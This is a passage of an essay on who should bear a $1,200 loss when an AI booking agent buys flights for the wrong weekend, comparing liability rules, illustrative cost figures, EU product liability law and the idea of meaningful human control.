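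The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not by itself entitle a European family to recover money spent on the wrong flights. The directive, which applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. If a defective agent wiped the family's holiday photographs, for example, the directive could cover the cost of restoring them. Lawyers call the money spent on the flights pure economic loss, and the directive's introductory text says that such a loss does not trigger liability by itself. The family would have to rely on national law, such as contract law, and on whatever the provider's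 terms allow.

### Six rules for a $1,200 loss

Wagman does not say why the agent chose the wrong weekend. Suppose the mother asked for "the first weekend in August" in a year when 1 August is a Sunday. She meant the 7th and 8th, but the agent booked flights for the weekend of 31 July, which is also a reasonable reading of her words. She can cancel everything for free except the flights, which cost $1,200. Her mandate set a spending limit but no dates.

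Making the agent itself pay would achieve nothing, since it has no money. Six other rules give these results:

| Rule | Who bears the $1,200 | What the rule can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the loss to whoever delegated | Whoever delegated carelessly, if anyone did | Blame |
| Hold the principal responsible | The mother | Payment |
| Divide it by control and expected benefit | The mother and the agent's provider | Payment |
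| Charge whoever could have prevented it most cheaply | Probably the provider | Payment |
| Let someone take responsibility without fault | Whoever accepts it, such as a card company | Payment and explanation |
| Insure against it | Everyone who pays a premium | Payment |

### Holding the person who delegated responsible

Porter's rule is attractive because there is always a decision to delegate, even when nobody chose the harmful result.

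The mother decided to let an agent book the trip, and the provider decided to release an agent that buys nonrefundable tickets without asking. The provider's decision is easier to criticise, because the provider could test how the agent handles vague dates, while the mother could rely only on the provider's advertising. If the provider knew that the agent often guessed and released it anyway, the provider is to blame. If the mother had already lost money this way and still told the agent to go ahead without questions, she shares the blame.

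But both decisions may have been reasonable. Tracing then leads to two careful parties, who may owe each other an explanation, but it doesn't settle who should bear the $1,200 loss. The rule is useful for identifying who is to blame, but it needs a second rule to assign the loss when nobody is at fault.

Holding the principal responsible avoids that problem. Whoever uses an agent benefits from its good purchases, so she should also bear the losses from its bad ones, and the airline should not have to investigate what she privately meant. An employer is in a similar position when an employee makes a mistake at work. Under this rule the mother bears the whole loss, as a term like Wells Fargo's also seems to imply.

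The rule is convincing when the loss must fall on either the mother or the airline. The airline sold a seat at the advertised price to an agent with authority to buy it, and it may have turned another customer away. The rule is much less convincing when the provider could bear the loss instead. The law makes employers pay partly because they can train and supervise their staff and spread losses over a whole business. A company that books 5,000 trips a year can treat a few wrong bookings as a cost of travel and press the provider for a better product. A family books one or two trips, cannot retrain the agent, and may not have $1,200 to spare.

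It also gives the wrong party a reason to be careful. If users always pay, a provider loses money from a bad booking only when customers notice and leave. The mother would have to pay under this rule whether or not she was at fault, so having to pay doesn't mean she deserves blame. She probably deserves none, because she used an ordinary phrase in an ordinary way.

### Dividing the loss

Splitting the $1,200 looks like a fair compromise. Control matters because people should answer for what they could have changed. Expected benefit is also relevant, since those who stand to gain from a risk should help pay for it.

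Suppose a judge finds that the provider had 75% of the control over the choice of weekend and the mother 25%. The trip would have saved her an afternoon worth $54, and the provider earns $6 on each booking, so she expected 90% of the benefit. One way to combine these figures is to average them:

mother: (25% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 57.5%, or $690

provider: (75% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 42.5%, or $510

Another is to multiply each party's control by its benefit and compare the results:

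mother: 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225

provider: 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075

Her share is then three quarters of the total, or $900, and the provider pays $300. Both methods use the same facts and the same principle, but their results differ by $210. The provider might earn $6 million from a million bookings. If its benefit from the whole business counts, and not just from this trip, it bears nearly all of the loss under the second method.

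Even if a legislature set the formula in advance, someone would have to estimate each party's control in every dispute, which would be expensive for a loss of this size. The benefit half of the rule also has no bearing on blame, since nobody deserves more blame for a wrong booking because she hoped to save an afternoon. Control is relevant to blame, but only together with what each party knew or should have known.

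### The cheapest check

Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in his work on accidents. The card industry has used something like it. When chip cards arrived, the industry assigned certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted chips, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

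The following figures are invented. Suppose agents get 2% of trips wrong, and each mistake costs $1,200. A user can check a trip herself, which takes $8 of her time. For $1 per trip, the provider can run a separate program that compares each booking with the user's request and asks her about any ambiguous dates. Either check reduces the error rate to 0.5%, so the expected loss per trip falls from $24 (0.02 × $1,200) to $6 (0.005 × $1,200), a saving of $18.

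For 1,000 trips, the costs are:

| Who checks | Cost of checking | Wrong trips | Losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 20 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Users | $8,000 | 5 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| The provider | $1,000 | 5 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Both | $9,000 | 1.25 | $1,500 | $10,500 |

The last row assumes that each check catches three quarters of the mistakes that the other one misses.

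If users bear the loss, a sensible user will check each trip, because spending $8 on a check saves her $18. The provider then has little reason to add its own check, and checks and remaining losses cost $14,000 over 1,000 trips. If the provider bears the loss, it will spend the $1 on its own check, and the total falls to $7,000. The provider can recover this by adding $7 to the price of each trip. Users are better off paying that than doing the checking themselves, which would cost them an average of $14 a trip, including remaining losses.

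Someone has to pay for the five trips that still go wrong. If the provider pays only when it has skipped the check, five families each lose $1,200 even though everyone behaved sensibly. They would also have to find out whether the provider ran the check, and the evidence would be on its computers. It seems better to make the provider pay for all five, which would cost it an average of $6 a trip. Users might then become careless and ask for "somewhere nice in August", but the provider could refuse to pay when a user had confirmed the actual dates on a screen that showed them clearly.

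Applying the rule requires figures that may not exist. The provider knows its own error rate, and has an interest in saying that checks are expensive and that users could easily do them. Who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost also depends on the mistake. The airline could easily have prevented the trouble with the bags by stating plainly that its counteroffer excluded them. Only the family knew how much it cared about the beach, so if nobody mentioned it, the mother could have prevented that mistake most easily by doing so. One trip can therefore involve three mistakes, each with a different party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, and a court would have to separate the complaint into those mistakes before it could apply the rule.

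A party is not to blame for a loss just because it could have prevented it cheaply. A provider that ran a good check and still missed one ambiguous date pays for the loss, but it did nothing wrong. If the provider knew, or should have known, that a $1 check would save its customers $18 and left it out to keep its costs down, it was careless, and it is to blame for exposing all its users to the risk, including those whose trips went well.

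### Paying without being at fault

A firm can also agree in advance to bear the loss. American Express has said it will cover errors involving AI agents in its own programme for agents' purchases, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*.

A card company that does this acts like Kiener's volunteer, and spares the mother from working out whether the model, the airline or her own wording was to blame. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) goes further, arguing that people who build autonomous systems *ought* to take responsibility for the harm these systems do, even when the builders are not at fault, because they are morally entangled with what they have made. On that view, the provider should take responsibility for the loss, and it would be wrong to rely on the card company's generosity.

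This rule entitles the family to an explanation of what happened as well as money. A card company would struggle to provide one if it cannot see how the agent interpreted "the first weekend". The provider can at least read the conversation and see that its software never asked her which weekend she meant.

However, the protection a promise gives depends on its wording. An "error involving the agent" clearly includes a payment made twice, but it is unclear whether it includes the agent's sensible reading of an ambiguous phrase, and the firm that wrote the promise will usually be the first to interpret it. A firm can also withdraw a promise when claims become expensive, which is when customers need it most. A moral duty of the kind Goetze describes is harder to withdraw, but it does not by itself get customers a refund.

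Insurance could cover the loss without anyone volunteering to bear it. Each user or provider would pay a small premium, and the insurer would refund any trip that went wrong through the agent's judgment, even if nobody was at fault. For a $1,200 trip, the premium would have to be at least $24 with an error rate of 2%, or $6 with an error rate of 0.5%, plus the insurer's own costs. No user or provider would have to lose the full $1,200 at once. Matthias's lost Mars vehicle is a similar case.

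In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that responsibility gaps can be welcome when people face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. Leaving such a choice to a machine can spare people some of the burden of having made it. This argument has some force when a hospital must decide which of two patients gets the last bed, but not for the family's trip, because one weekend was right, the other was wrong, and no one had to sacrifice anything important to find out which.

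The practical objection to insurance is that it can weaken a provider's reason to prevent mistakes. If every provider pays the same premium, one that spends $1 on checks gets no discount for it. An insurer can solve this by basing premiums on each provider's error rate, since the $1 check would then save the provider $18 in premiums. But to know whom to charge, the insurer needs to know who would otherwise be liable. Wagman makes the converse point that once the law has assigned a risk to someone, an insurer can price it.

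Insurance therefore works better as a supplement to the cheapest-prevention rule than as a replacement for it. The provider would owe the refund and could insure against having to pay many at once. People could still blame a provider that had ignored complaints about wrong dates. But if the insurer settled each claim without asking how it arose, the complaints might never reach anyone who could see the pattern.

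These rules can apply together, although the table does not show this. The airline can keep the $1,200 because the mother is bound by her agent's purchase, and she can then recover it from the provider because the provider could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. Whether either of them is to blame depends on what they knew. Wagman warns that private standards are unlikely to produce such an arrangement, because the AI developers, payment companies and shopping platforms writing them would each prefer the loss to fall on somebody else. Legislators therefore have a good reason to set the default, at least for consumers, who have no part in writing the standards.

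### What meaningful human control would have required

Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and ChatGPT Wallet currently requires human approval for every purchase. Wagman thinks this safeguard will not and should not last, because an agent that needs approval every time is only "a faster checkout button". Bank of America and Wagman disagree partly about what approval achieves.

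"Meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a soldier might press a button without understanding the consequences. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

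Human approval of each step is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. Suppose the mother had approved the flights in Wallet. A screen reading "2 adults, 2 children, 31 July, $1,200" would have given her a chance to notice the date. But if this was her ninth approval of the evening, after the hotel, car, airport parking and several boat trip tickets, she might well have scanned her face without reading the screen. She would have had formal control, and the firm would have had a record of her consent, but the booking would still have gone against her reason for choosing the other weekend.

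The invented figures show how many approvals are worthwhile. A user's check costs $8 and lowers the error rate by 1.5 percentage points, so if nobody else checks, it pays for itself only when a mistake would cost more than about $533:

$8 ÷ 0.015 ≈ $533

If the provider already checks, the error rate is only 0.5% to begin with. Her check then lowers it by a further 0.375 points, and is worthwhile only when more than about $2,133 is at stake:

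$8 ÷ 0.00375 ≈ $2,133

On these figures, she should not have to review a $1,200 booking in full, let alone a $30 shirt. The agent could instead ask her, "Do you mean 31 July or 7 August?" She could answer in a few seconds, and the agent needs to ask only when the dates are ambiguous and the tickets are nonrefundable. Asking would satisfy the tracking condition better than nine face scans, because it brings her actual reason into the decision. Where an airline allows free cancellation for a day, the agent could book at once and send her the dates in the morning.

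The tracing condition requires the provider to have someone who knows how often the agent gets dates wrong, has the authority to stop it from buying nonrefundable tickets, and accepts that the decision is theirs. If nobody has that job, the provider is responsible for the gap, like the retailer that assigned no one to check its software's prices.
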